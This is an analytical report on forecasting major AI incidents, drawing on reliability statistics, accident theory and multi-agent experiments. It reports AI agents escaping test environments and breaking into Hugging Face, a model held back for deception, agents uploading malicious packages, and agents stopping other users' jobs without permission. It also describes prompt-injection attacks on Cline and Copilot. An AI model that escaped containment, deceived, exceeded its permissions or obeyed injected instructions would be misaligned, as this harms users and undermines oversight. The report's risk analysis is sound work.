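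The number of paying customers is a somewhat better measure, because the more capable agents mostly require a subscription. IT之家 gives about 15.5 million at the end of 2024 (a media estimate) and more than 100 million in December 2026. The number grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than weekly users have grown recently.

Spending reflects the amount of work AI does better than user counts do, and it ranks the companies differently. According to Mediasat, Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers in November and took in $17 billion in its latest quarter, while OpenAI takes in $10 billion a quarter from far more people. A forecaster who counted users would treat Anthropic's models as a small part of the total exposure, even though customers pay more for them than for OpenAI's. But spending underestimates growth when prices fall. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September 2026, costs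 a fifth as much as GPT-6.1 Astra and is nearly as advanced, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*. Customers who switched to a model at a fifth of the price could run five times as many tasks without spending more.

The number of tasks that agents carry out would be better still, but the figures OpenAI gave in December are counts of people. A count of tasks would also give a restaurant booking the same weight as an operation on an electricity grid. The best measure for a major incident is therefore the amount of work that AI does with access to critical systems, such as grids, hospital networks and payment systems. This amount can grow much faster than total use. If total use grows by half each year and the share of it in critical systems doubles each year, dangerous exposure triples each year. This growth rate gives the 67% and 43%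 in the last row of the table above.

Public figures for that share are hard to find, so forecasters have to guess. Spending is probably the best substitute for now. The number of users is better suited to forecasting harm from chatbot conversations, where each user is a separate chance of harm.

### How much use it takes to prove safety

Self-driving cars have a clear unit of exposure, the mile. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far they would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse than the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a death at that rate, the chance of driving n miles without one is R^n, and the confidence is 1 − R^n. Setting the confidence to 95% and solving for n gives 275 million miles. The rule of three gives the same answer,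 since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million.

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to show that its death rate is no worse than that of human drivers. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. More common harms are much easier to check. American drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate is no worse.

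Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has now driven about the required distance. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gives its total up to September 2025. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had passed 270 million driverless miles, so its cars added more exposure in those nine months than in their whole earlier history. The company had already given its pace as over 4 million miles a week, which would have taken it past 275 million in July.

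Waymo's record doesn't complete Kalra and Paddock's proof, which requires that nobody die. Waymo instead reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, while the human death rate covers every kind of road. Still, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. Most of that evidence comes from carrying the public, at a scale that no test fleet of 100 cars could have matched.

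Littlewood and Strigini reached a more general version of this conclusion two decades before Kalra and Paddock. They started from the requirement that critical aircraft systems have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Under the flat prior, a system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running for the same time again. Engineers would therefore have to watch a system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before they could give it an even chance of running for another billion.

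With a stronger prior, a shorter test is enough, but the conclusion then depends mostly on the prior. In one of their examples, engineers want a 50% chance that a program will run for a million hours without failing, and they have tested it for a thousand hours without a failure. One prior that would let them conclude this already gave the program a 46% chance before the test began, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

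Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the argument and found it still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the results were only as trustworthy as the test environment. That is a serious limitation for AI, as the Hugging Face attack showed when agents escaped the environment meant to contain them. Littlewood and Strigini also explained that the limit on how much reliability anyone can prove depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it, rejecting a common reading of their earlier paper that the limit is a fixed number. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* finds a similar tension in the international safety standard IEC 61508, which highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability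 that way.

This means that nobody can estimate a rate of major AI incidents as low as 1% a year from the record alone. Someone who believes the rate is that low must have other reasons, such as the history of other technologies or an argument about how the systems work.

### Older models as evidence about newer ones

The four years without a major incident cover many different models, most of which companies have since replaced. Littlewood and Strigini give two reasons a forecast for a new product can be wrong when it relies on older ones: the older products may be too small a sample, or the new product may differ from them in some way that matters. Engineers can't calculate the second kind of error because they have no accepted measure of how similar two programs are. Even if that error is zero, the sample is weak evidence. If a company has released ten models without a major incident,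 Laplace's rule still gives a 1 in 12 chance, about 8%, that the next model will cause one.

Companies fix faults, which is a reason to expect newer models to be safer. Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 68% fewer answers with factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant in OpenAI's own tests on medical, legal and financial questions. If every kind of risk fell that fast, it would more than offset a doubling of use. But progress on factual errors may not carry over to very different failures, such as an agent breaking into a server. TVN24 reports that in September 2026 OpenAI dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its annual conference because the model strayed from its instructions too often and tended to deceive. This is evidence that a newer model can be worse in the ways that matter most for a major incident,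 and that companies catch some of these models before release.

Debugging also tends to remove the common faults first and leave the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A single copy would almost never trigger a given fault of this kind, but a million copies running all the time would trigger it 200 times a year. Wide deployment can therefore expose faults that stayed hidden through years of smaller use, even if the software never changes.

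A forecaster can allow for differences between models by giving older years less weight. If use is constant, halving a year's weight for each year of its age reduces the four years without an incident to the equivalent of 1.9, and raises the chance of an incident in year five from 20% to 35% under the flat prior. Counting only the latest year raises it to 50%. The chance rises because giving old data less weight moves the forecast back towards the flat prior, which is very pessimistic, and not because there is any new evidence that AI is dangerous.

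### Kinds of incident that the record could not contain

The formulas above treat a major incident as a single kind of event that could have happened at any time since 2022, but some possible causes are newer than that. For example, always-on agents that can sign in to people's accounts could hardly have caused one before OpenAI and others began to sell them, so the incident-free record for that cause covers only months.

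*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses a broader version of this mistake, which Nassim Nicholas Taleb named the Lucretius problem. It is the tendency to believe that every possible kind of harm has already occurred, and that nothing can be worse than the worst case on record. The paper divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not yet seen, and those nobody has thought of.

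The paper borrows a model from insurance, in which events arrive at random and each causes a loss of random size. An analyst who relies only on history estimates the rate by dividing the number of events by the time observed, then uses that estimate to calculate the uncertainty. If no events have happened, both are zero, so the analyst would be certain that there is no risk. The gamma formula avoids this error for the rate, but a record with no events still gives no information about how large the first loss will be.

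Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed scenarios of catastrophes and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. They show that someone who overlooks imagined events will underestimate the expected loss. In an invented example, an event with a rate of 0.05 a year and a cost of $5 billion has an expected cost of $250 million a year. An analyst who gives the event only a fifth of its proper weight underestimates that cost by $200 million a year. The result holds only if the underwriters' estimates are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of imagined events can't be checked against reality, and that anxious experts could greatly exaggerate both the probability and the damage.

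If a forecaster uses a separate flat prior for each kind of event, the overall forecast depends on how many kinds they count. Suppose they divide major incidents into cyberattacks and physical accidents, and neither has happened in four years. Each then has a 20% chance in year five, and the chance of at least one is 36%. With ten kinds it is 89%, though nothing about AI has changed. A flat prior therefore can't express ignorance about every kind of event at once.

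### Choosing the prior on purpose

The obvious remedy is to base the prior on past cases. Tom Davidson developed a way to do this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy that forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and as cheaply. He first applied Laplace's rule to the 64 years since the field of AI began in 1956 and got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. He rejected that figure because the rule also implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten.

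His alternative, which he calls a semi-informative prior, has four inputs:

- the chance of the event in the first trial
- the date from which to count trials
- the definition of a trial, such as a year or a given increase in computing power
- a number that controls how quickly a clean record lowers the estimate

The first-trial chance affects the estimate most. Davidson looked at how long ambitious research projects had taken and chose a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 per year, with 1 in 300 as his central value. With a 1956 start, the central value gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting trials by computing power instead of years raises this to 15%, because computing power was growing so fast that a disproportionate share of the trials fell in the coming years. His final estimate, a weighted average of several versions, was 8%, and plausible inputs gave a range from 1% to 18%.

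AI has advanced so far since 2021 that the 8% estimate now looks much too low. Davidson had warned that the method deliberately ignores evidence about how close researchers are to the goal. A forecast of a major incident made in the same way would also ignore warning signs, so it would not change when agents start to break into other companies' servers.

The method is still useful for combining AI's own record with the base rates from older technologies. If the first-year chance is 1 in N, Davidson's standard version is the gamma formula with a = 1 and b = N − 1. The reference classes give rates of 0.009 to 0.1 a year, which correspond to first-year chances of very roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. The table applies the formula to these two chances, to a middle value, and to Laplace's 1 in 2.

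| Chance in the first year | Year five, constant use | Year five, use doubles yearly | Next three years, constant use | Next three years, use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 12% | 3% | 50% |
| 1 in 45 | 2% | 21% | 6% | 65% |
| 1 in 10 | 7% | 40% | 19% | 82% |
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 17% | 50% | 38% | 88% |

If use stays constant, four years without an incident hardly change the base rates. A first-year chance of 1 in 100 falls to 1 in 104, and a chance of 1 in 10 falls to 1 in 14. The three-year chances are close to those from the reference classes alone, except that the top of the range drops from 26% to 19%. The figures in those columns therefore come almost entirely from the prior.

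The columns for doubling are probably too high. They require dangerous use to double every year from 2023 to 2029 with no improvement in safety, but the number of ChatGPT users grew by only half in the past year. They also count some growth twice, because railways, aviation and computer networks were growing during the years that produced the base rates. A rate of 1 in 10 therefore describes an average year in the spread of a technology better than it describes the year after ChatGPT's release. If the 1 in 10 applies to a year of AI use at the 2026 level, the chance for year five under doubling falls from 40% to 16%.

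## Complexity, shared failures and eroding safety margins

A forecast based on the number of incidents per unit of use assumes that AI systems fail independently. But many of these systems run the same few models and act on each other's output, so one fault can spread through several of them or affect all of them at once. A forecast based on past small accidents could therefore underestimate the chance of large ones. The risk can also rise during a period without incidents, because the people who supervise AI may become less careful.

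### Normal accidents

The best-known theory of why complicated systems fail comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that occasional serious accidents are unavoidable in systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts of the system affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Coupling is tight when each step follows the last quickly and with little slack, so people have no time to work out what is happening. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, because a muddled decision can usually wait until next term. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow thought that nuclear power stations had both properties. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

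His main example was the accident at Three Mile Island, which began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979:

1. The pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped. With less water to carry heat away, the reactor's coolant grew hotter and its pressure rose.
2. Backup pumps started, but workers had left valves closed after maintenance, so no water got through.
3. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, and the reactor shut down within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open.
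4. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.
5. Coolant escaped through the valve. Emergency pumps began to replace it, but a gauge suggested that the system was too full, so the operators cut the flow.
6. After more than two hours, the staff closed a second valve and stopped the leak. The core was already partly uncovered, and about half of it melted.

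Each fault was small, and the plant had a safeguard against most of them. The damage came from the combination, which the operators could not see from their instruments. Perrow also warned that safeguards add new interactions. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added as a safety measure broke loose and blocked coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, argued that Three Mile Island was a more ordinary management failure. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at a power station in Ohio, and the operators had also cut the emergency water, but they noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. The manufacturer knew about the incident but did not clearly warn other plants, so a better-run industry might have prevented the accident without simplifying the reactor.

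### The reply from high-reliability organisations

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and tightly coupled, yet they had very few serious accidents for the amount of dangerous work they did. The researchers credited constant training, backup staff and equipment, leaders who put safety first, and letting whoever is closest to a problem make the decision, as when a junior sailor on a carrier stops a landing.

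Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. The absence of any accidental nuclear explosion seems to support the Berkeley school, but Sagan found many near misses, some of which the safeguards had helped to cause. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove towards the runway and stopped them.

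Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow, partly because military units often hid their mistakes or explained them away instead of learning from them. A defender of the Berkeley school could answer that somebody did stop the aircraft. Either a very safe organisation or a lucky one could have the same clean record.

AI agents with access to email, code and payments have both of Perrow's properties. Any text an agent reads may change what it does next, and it can act faster than a person can check. Perrow's theory therefore predicts that several small faults will combine to cause serious accidents, and that some accidents will start in the monitoring tools meant to prevent them. The Berkeley research predicts that companies that rehearse failures, report near misses and let any employee stop a run will have far fewer accidents than others with the same technology. By that standard,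 OpenAI was not yet a high-reliability organisation in June 2026. Its on-call staff let a suspicious test continue that month, and two weeks later agents broke into Hugging Face.

### One fault in many places

A common-cause failure is one fault that makes many systems fail at once because they share a component. Suppose, with hypothetical figures, that 10,000 firms each use a different AI system, and each system has a 0.1% chance a year of a serious failure costing $200,000. If the failures are independent, about ten firms will have one each year on average, at a total cost of about $2 million, and the chance of 25 or more in a year is less than one in 10,000. Now suppose that all the firms use the same model, which has a flaw with a 1% chance a year of making every copy fail together. At the same cost per firm, that failure would cost $2 billion and be a major incident.

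A forecaster who watched these firms for four years would probably see about 40 scattered failures and no sign of the shared flaw, which has a 96% chance of staying hidden that long. If they extrapolated from those failures, they would put the chance of a billion-dollar event close to zero, although it is 1% a year.

Systems that share a model fail simultaneously only if something triggers a flaw everywhere at about the same time, such as a faulty update or an attack that works on one copy and therefore on all of them. A flaw that only rare requests expose would cause scattered failures.

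Agents with the same information can also make the same choice when the group needs them to differ. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents divided their requests between two resources, A and B. To finish all eight jobs, a group had to send at least six requests to A and at least two to B. In one condition all nine agents saw the same number, and in another each saw a different one. One model's agents sent nearly the same total number of requests to A in both conditions, 160 and 158 out of 216. But when the agents saw different numbers, nine of the 24 groups finished every job. A model's average behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what a group of its copies will do.

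Shared flaws weaken backups as well. Suppose an agent misses one dangerous command in 1,000 and a second agent with the same error rate checks its work. If their errors are independent, both miss one command in a million. If the agents share a tenth of their errors because they run the same model, both miss about one in 10,000, a hundred times as many. Using a different model as the checker helps, but probably not enough to make the errors independent. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program independently. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance.

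The clearest recent common-cause failure happened on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers that ran its software. It involved no AI malfunction. According to the company's analysis, the file required 21 pieces of input but the software supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. Earlier tests had not exposed the mismatch, and CrowdStrike did not stage the release. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, had crashed by then.

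Those computers were concentrated in airlines, hospitals, banks and other large organisations. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at about $550 million. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest 500 American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Much of that was lost business, which does not count towards the threshold for a major incident. Delta attributed $170 million of its loss to extra expenses. If extra expenses made up the same share of the $5.4 billion, which is only a guess, they would come to about $1.7 billion, enough for a major incident if AI had been the cause.

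An AI company could make the same kind of mistake by changing a model that thousands of firms use. Recovery would be easier in some ways. The crashed Windows computers could not download a fix, so staff had to repair many by hand, while a company that runs a model on its own servers can restore the old version for everyone. But unlike a crashed computer, a faulty agent may go on deleting records or sending payments until someone notices, and restoring the old model does not reverse those actions. Releasing changes in stages reduces both risks, which supports the Berkeley school's view that good practice can make a tightly coupled system safer.

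### What happens when agents work in teams

Companies usually test a model as a single agent, but increasingly use it in teams. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team behaves as safely as one agent running on the same model. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 patient records to work from, and the researchers tested the program on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs an average of $1,445.

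The researchers compared a single agent doing the whole job with a manager agent that divided it among eight programmer agents, which could not message each other. They ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Anthropic models. With every model, teams caught fewer sepsis cases on average than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five or less for the other two. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, however. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to trade views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

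The main explanation was diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely to test the finished product, to notice that it would miss sick patients, or to fix it if they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but in the recommender task they consistently explained part of it for only one model.

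Reviews and a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and for one agent to be responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's work. Results were broadly similar on ten consulting tasks with an older model, Opus 4.1.

These results warrant some caution. The AI annotator that labelled the agents' behaviour had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. A team that treated fewer patients also came closer to the cost goal, so part of the gap reflects a different trade-off between two stated goals. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models.

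A team can also do badly when each agent works for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving everyone with a team of agents serving one person each, across 77 scenarios in four settings. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single agent running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for a team whose members could message each other and 7% for a team without messaging. Many agents in large teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

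In a simulated clinic, agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar. When the facts about each patient arrived over several calls, teams running on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 57% of cases and a single agent in 93%. In 80% of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end, so missing information was often not the problem. More communication did not always help either, as Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81% of cases without direct messages and 70% with them.

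A third setting resembles one of Perrow's tightly coupled systems. Agents ordered food or booked travel for a group, and one person had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. Someone had almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of runs that agent ordered before reading it. The researchers then reran earlier failures with a rule that added slack by blocking the order while messages were unread. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 45% without the rule.

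Both experiments support the Berkeley school to some extent, because simple changes in organisation closed much of the gap and sometimes reversed it. With clearer instructions, the Opus 5 clinic team reached 95%, above the single agent's 84%. But the remedies did not transfer well between tasks. Appointing a leader helped with the computing budget but made almost no difference to the group orders. Paliskara and colleagues also note that a leader may not be available when agents from unrelated users meet in a shared system.

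The harm in these experiments was simulated, so they do not show how often real accidents happen. But the same model can behave much worse in a team than alone, by an amount that is hard to predict, so forecasters have reason to be careful with safety tests and clean records from single agents.

### How a clean record can erode safety

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in one of its booster rockets had failed in cold weather. After earlier flights, engineers had found that hot gas was damaging these seals, which the design did not allow for. But because the shuttle kept coming back safely, engineers and managers gradually accepted more damage as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that the managers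 had mostly followed NASA's rules, but the level of risk they considered acceptable had gradually risen.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in an essay that programmer Simon Willison discussed on his blog (Willison, 2025). Rehberger argued that companies treat language models' output as reliable even though the models do not consistently follow instructions, especially when an attacker is involved. He wrote that "organizations confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Because things usually go well, companies let agents take more consequential actions and sometimes stop checking them.

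Suppose an agent attempts a disastrous action 0.1 times a year on average, and a human reviewer catches 95% of the dangerous actions they look at. In the first year people review every action, so the hazard rate is 0.005 a year. After each year without a disaster, the company halves the share of actions it reviews.

| Year | Share of actions reviewed | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.005 |
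| 2 | 50% | 0.053 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.076 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 0.088 |

All the inputs are invented. The hazard rate rises almost eighteenfold while the agent stays the same, and there is still an 80% chance that all four years pass without a disaster. A forecaster who gives those four years equal weight when estimating the fifth year's risk will underestimate it.

Safety margins can also widen. In July, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". Cherny was describing his own company's product, however, and a safer model may encourage people to supervise it less. Near misses can also restore caution. Mowshowitz reports in *What Also Happened* that OpenAI paused its most advanced model after it escaped a test environment on 20 September 2026, and that the company had become much quicker to respond since the Hugging Face attack.

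### Willison's "Challenger disaster"

In January, Willison (2026) predicted in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* that "we're due a Challenger disaster with respect to coding agent security" within a year. He reasoned that many people, including himself, give coding agents almost unlimited access to their computers and relax when nothing bad happens. The worst version he could imagine was a worm that spreads by prompt injection, infecting a programmer's computer and adding itself to the software packages the programmer publishes.

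He had made similar predictions before. In an interview released by the podcast Screaming in the Cloud in August 2025, he was "very confident" that a headline-grabbing breach of this kind would happen within six months, but it did not. In January he admitted that he made such a prediction every six months and that it kept failing. In April 2026 he was still warning of a Challenger disaster in *An AI state of the union*, an episode of Lenny's Podcast.

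Several events in 2026 came close to what he described. An attacker hid instructions in the title of a bug report for Cline, a coding agent. An AI tool that sorted bug reports followed the instructions, which let the attacker steal the credentials for publishing Cline's software. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports that people downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times in eight hours. It installed another AI agent without permission, but according to Willison, the attacker did nothing more dangerous. In July, Willison (2026) described a hidden instruction that makes Microsoft's Copilot copy it into new documents, from which it can spread. Researchers had found this weakness and reported it to Microsoft, so this worm was only a demonstration.

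The Hugging Face attack was far more prominent than either, and it involved agents with too much freedom. But nobody had tricked them with a prompt injection, and they were part of a laboratory test rather than being used by programmers who had grown careless. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, the same was true of OpenAI agents that uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a library of shared code. OpenAI called their actions "benign".

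The prediction has therefore not come true so far, with about a month left. Willison (2026) seems to agree, since his index to a podcast recorded on 16 November lists one topic as "The Challenger disaster that didn't happen: prompt injection". The Binance theft could still change the outcome if investigators find that the thieves used prompt injection to hijack the company's AI tool.

Willison's diagnosis was more accurate than the prediction he based on it. Mowshowitz notes in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* that OpenAI's models had escaped test environments and set off warnings for months before the attack. Continuing to test after repeated escapes is a good example of normalised deviance. Willison was right that people were taking growing risks, but he could not tell from this when an accident would happen or which kind would come first.

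His record also counts against high estimates of the rate. If he meant an 80% chance in both August 2025 and January 2026, and the forecasts were independent, the chance that both would fail was 4%. If the true chance was 20% each time, the chance that both would fail was 64%.

### Using complexity in a forecast

Complexity affects the probability of a catastrophe more than that of a major incident. A 10% chance of a major incident within three years is in the middle of the range that other technologies suggest. If one major incident in 100 grows into a catastrophe when systems fail separately, the three-year chance of a catastrophe is about 0.1%. If shared models raise that proportion to one in 20, the chance of a catastrophe rises to about 0.5%, while the chance of a major incident stays at 10%. Both proportions are assumptions, and nobody has the data to replace them with estimates.

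Eroding safety margins are a reason to assume that the hazard rate rises over time. If the rate behind that 10% grows by 25% a year after the first year, the three-year chance becomes 12%. This increase should reflect only weaker supervision and tighter connections between systems, so that a forecaster who has already allowed for growing use doesn't count that growth twice. Neither adjustment is a basis for predicting a particular date.

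A sceptic can object that no record could disprove the claim that "accidents are inevitable", because its supporters can count any disaster as confirmation and, if none happens, say that one is still on its way. Perrow's own work shows the problem. In 1984 he wrote that more accidents like Three Mile Island would come soon, and Chernobyl followed two years later. Yet he later judged that Chernobyl, like the Challenger disaster, was not a normal accident in his sense, because ordinary failures and poor management explained it, not the mechanism behind his forecast.

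The objection is sound against the simple claim that a major incident is inevitable, but it is weaker against claims about things people can measure, such as how many hospitals and banks depend on one model, what share of agents' actions a person approves, and whether AI companies release updates in stages. A forecaster who raises the estimate because these safeguards are weak should say by how much, and lower it if they improve.

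## Why no undisputed disaster has happened yet

Many of the safeguards around AI are weak, yet apart from the disputed Minab and Binance cases, no AI failure has met the threshold for a major incident. Forecasters need to know why, because some explanations would hold for years and others may already be out of date. If hospitals and power companies have been slow to adopt AI, the risk will rise gradually as they catch up. If attackers had no capable models until this spring, the lack of major incidents before then is poor evidence about the next two years.

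### AI has been slow to reach dangerous work

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who doubt estimates of extinction risk, make the best-known argument that AI will be adopted slowly in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish three stages: researchers invent AI methods, companies build products with them, and people decide to use those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but harm comes mainly from use, which they expect to spread over decades, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

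Their evidence includes a list of about 50 ways organisations use software to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, such as estimating whether a parent will mistreat a child. Most rely on decades-old statistical methods, and none uses a transformer, the design behind today's language models. One reason for caution is that complicated models can fail in ways that tests miss. A tool from the health software company Epic seemed accurate at predicting sepsis, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. During development, the model had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect an infection.

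On this view, the early failures of generative AI were embarrassing rather than deadly because companies released poorly tested systems where little was at stake. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became erratic in long conversations that its developers had apparently not expected. Self-driving cars, which can kill, took more than two decades to develop because engineers had to expand each round of road testing cautiously.

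The sepsis tool is also evidence against the theory, since hospitals were using it before anyone discovered how badly it worked. Rules can also come late. Narayanan and Kapoor cite trading curbs as good regulation, but regulators introduced them only after the Flash Crash. Some of the essay's adoption figures are also old. Its estimate that generative AI accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of American work hours is for August 2024, and ChatGPT now has nearly five times as many weekly users as it had that October. Infrastructure operators have already adopted AI too. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns in its annual report that AI inside hospitals, airports and power stations has already given attackers more to exploit.

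Slow adoption explains the lack of accidents in regulated industries fairly well. It explains much less about misuse, or about agents that break into systems nobody meant them to use, because neither has to wait for a regulator's approval. If the theory is right, the chance that an AI malfunction kills 100 people in a hospital network or on a railway should rise gradually through 2028.

### People still check the work

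In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people and organisations will keep control of AI, and that controlling it will take up a growing share of people's jobs. An agent that drafts a payment or a treatment plan can do little harm if a person has to approve it first. Such checks have probably prevented some serious accidents, but it is hard to say how many because errors caught this way rarely leave a public record. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people should choose to keep control, so their argument is partly a recommendation.

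Human checks help only if the person has enough time to act. In one set of attacks in October 2026, described below, hackers went from first connection to lasting control of a machine in less than 15 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026). Someone who checked security alerts once an hour would have been too late.

Growth in use is a bigger problem. Suppose a company's agents take 100 consequential actions a day and its staff review 50. Two years later, the agents take 500 a day and twice as many staff review 100. The number of unreviewed actions has risen from 50 to 400. If human checks are the main reason no undisputed disaster has happened, the next two years will be considerably more dangerous than the last two unless companies restrict what agents can do without approval.

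### The dangerous abilities are new

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of the model's hacking ability. Only selected organisations could use it, to secure their software. After officials had tested the model, British ministers wrote to businesses on 15 April, saying it was "substantially more capable" at attacks than earlier systems. Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the government-backed AI Security Institute found the cyber abilities of leading models doubling about every four months, compared with every eight months earlier. At the faster rate, these abilities would increase 64-fold in two years, rather than eightfold.

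A more measured outside review in June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The restriction on this class of model was also brief. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

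If no disaster has happened because the ability to cause one was missing, the relevant disaster-free period for cyberattacks is only about eight months, and the zero-event formulas are of little use over so short a period. If this explanation is right, serious attacks should also have become more common since the spring, and there are signs that they have. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and in December it published a warning titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

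Accidents depend much less on ability. The CrowdStrike file that crashed 8.5 million computers had no abilities, and a mediocre model with access to the wrong controls could do comparable damage. The fact that AI's abilities are new explains why criminals have not yet caused a disaster with it, but not why careless companies haven't caused one. New abilities also help defenders, so a 64-fold increase in ability would not mean a 64-fold increase in risk.

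### Attackers have easier methods, and defences often work

Most attackers do not need an advanced AI system. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026 and helped with 337, of which 80 were nationally significant. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: phishing, misuse of valid accounts, attacks on public-facing applications, or attacks on remote services. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026) reports that none of the AI use the NCSC saw in real attacks that year had enabled a new class of attack.

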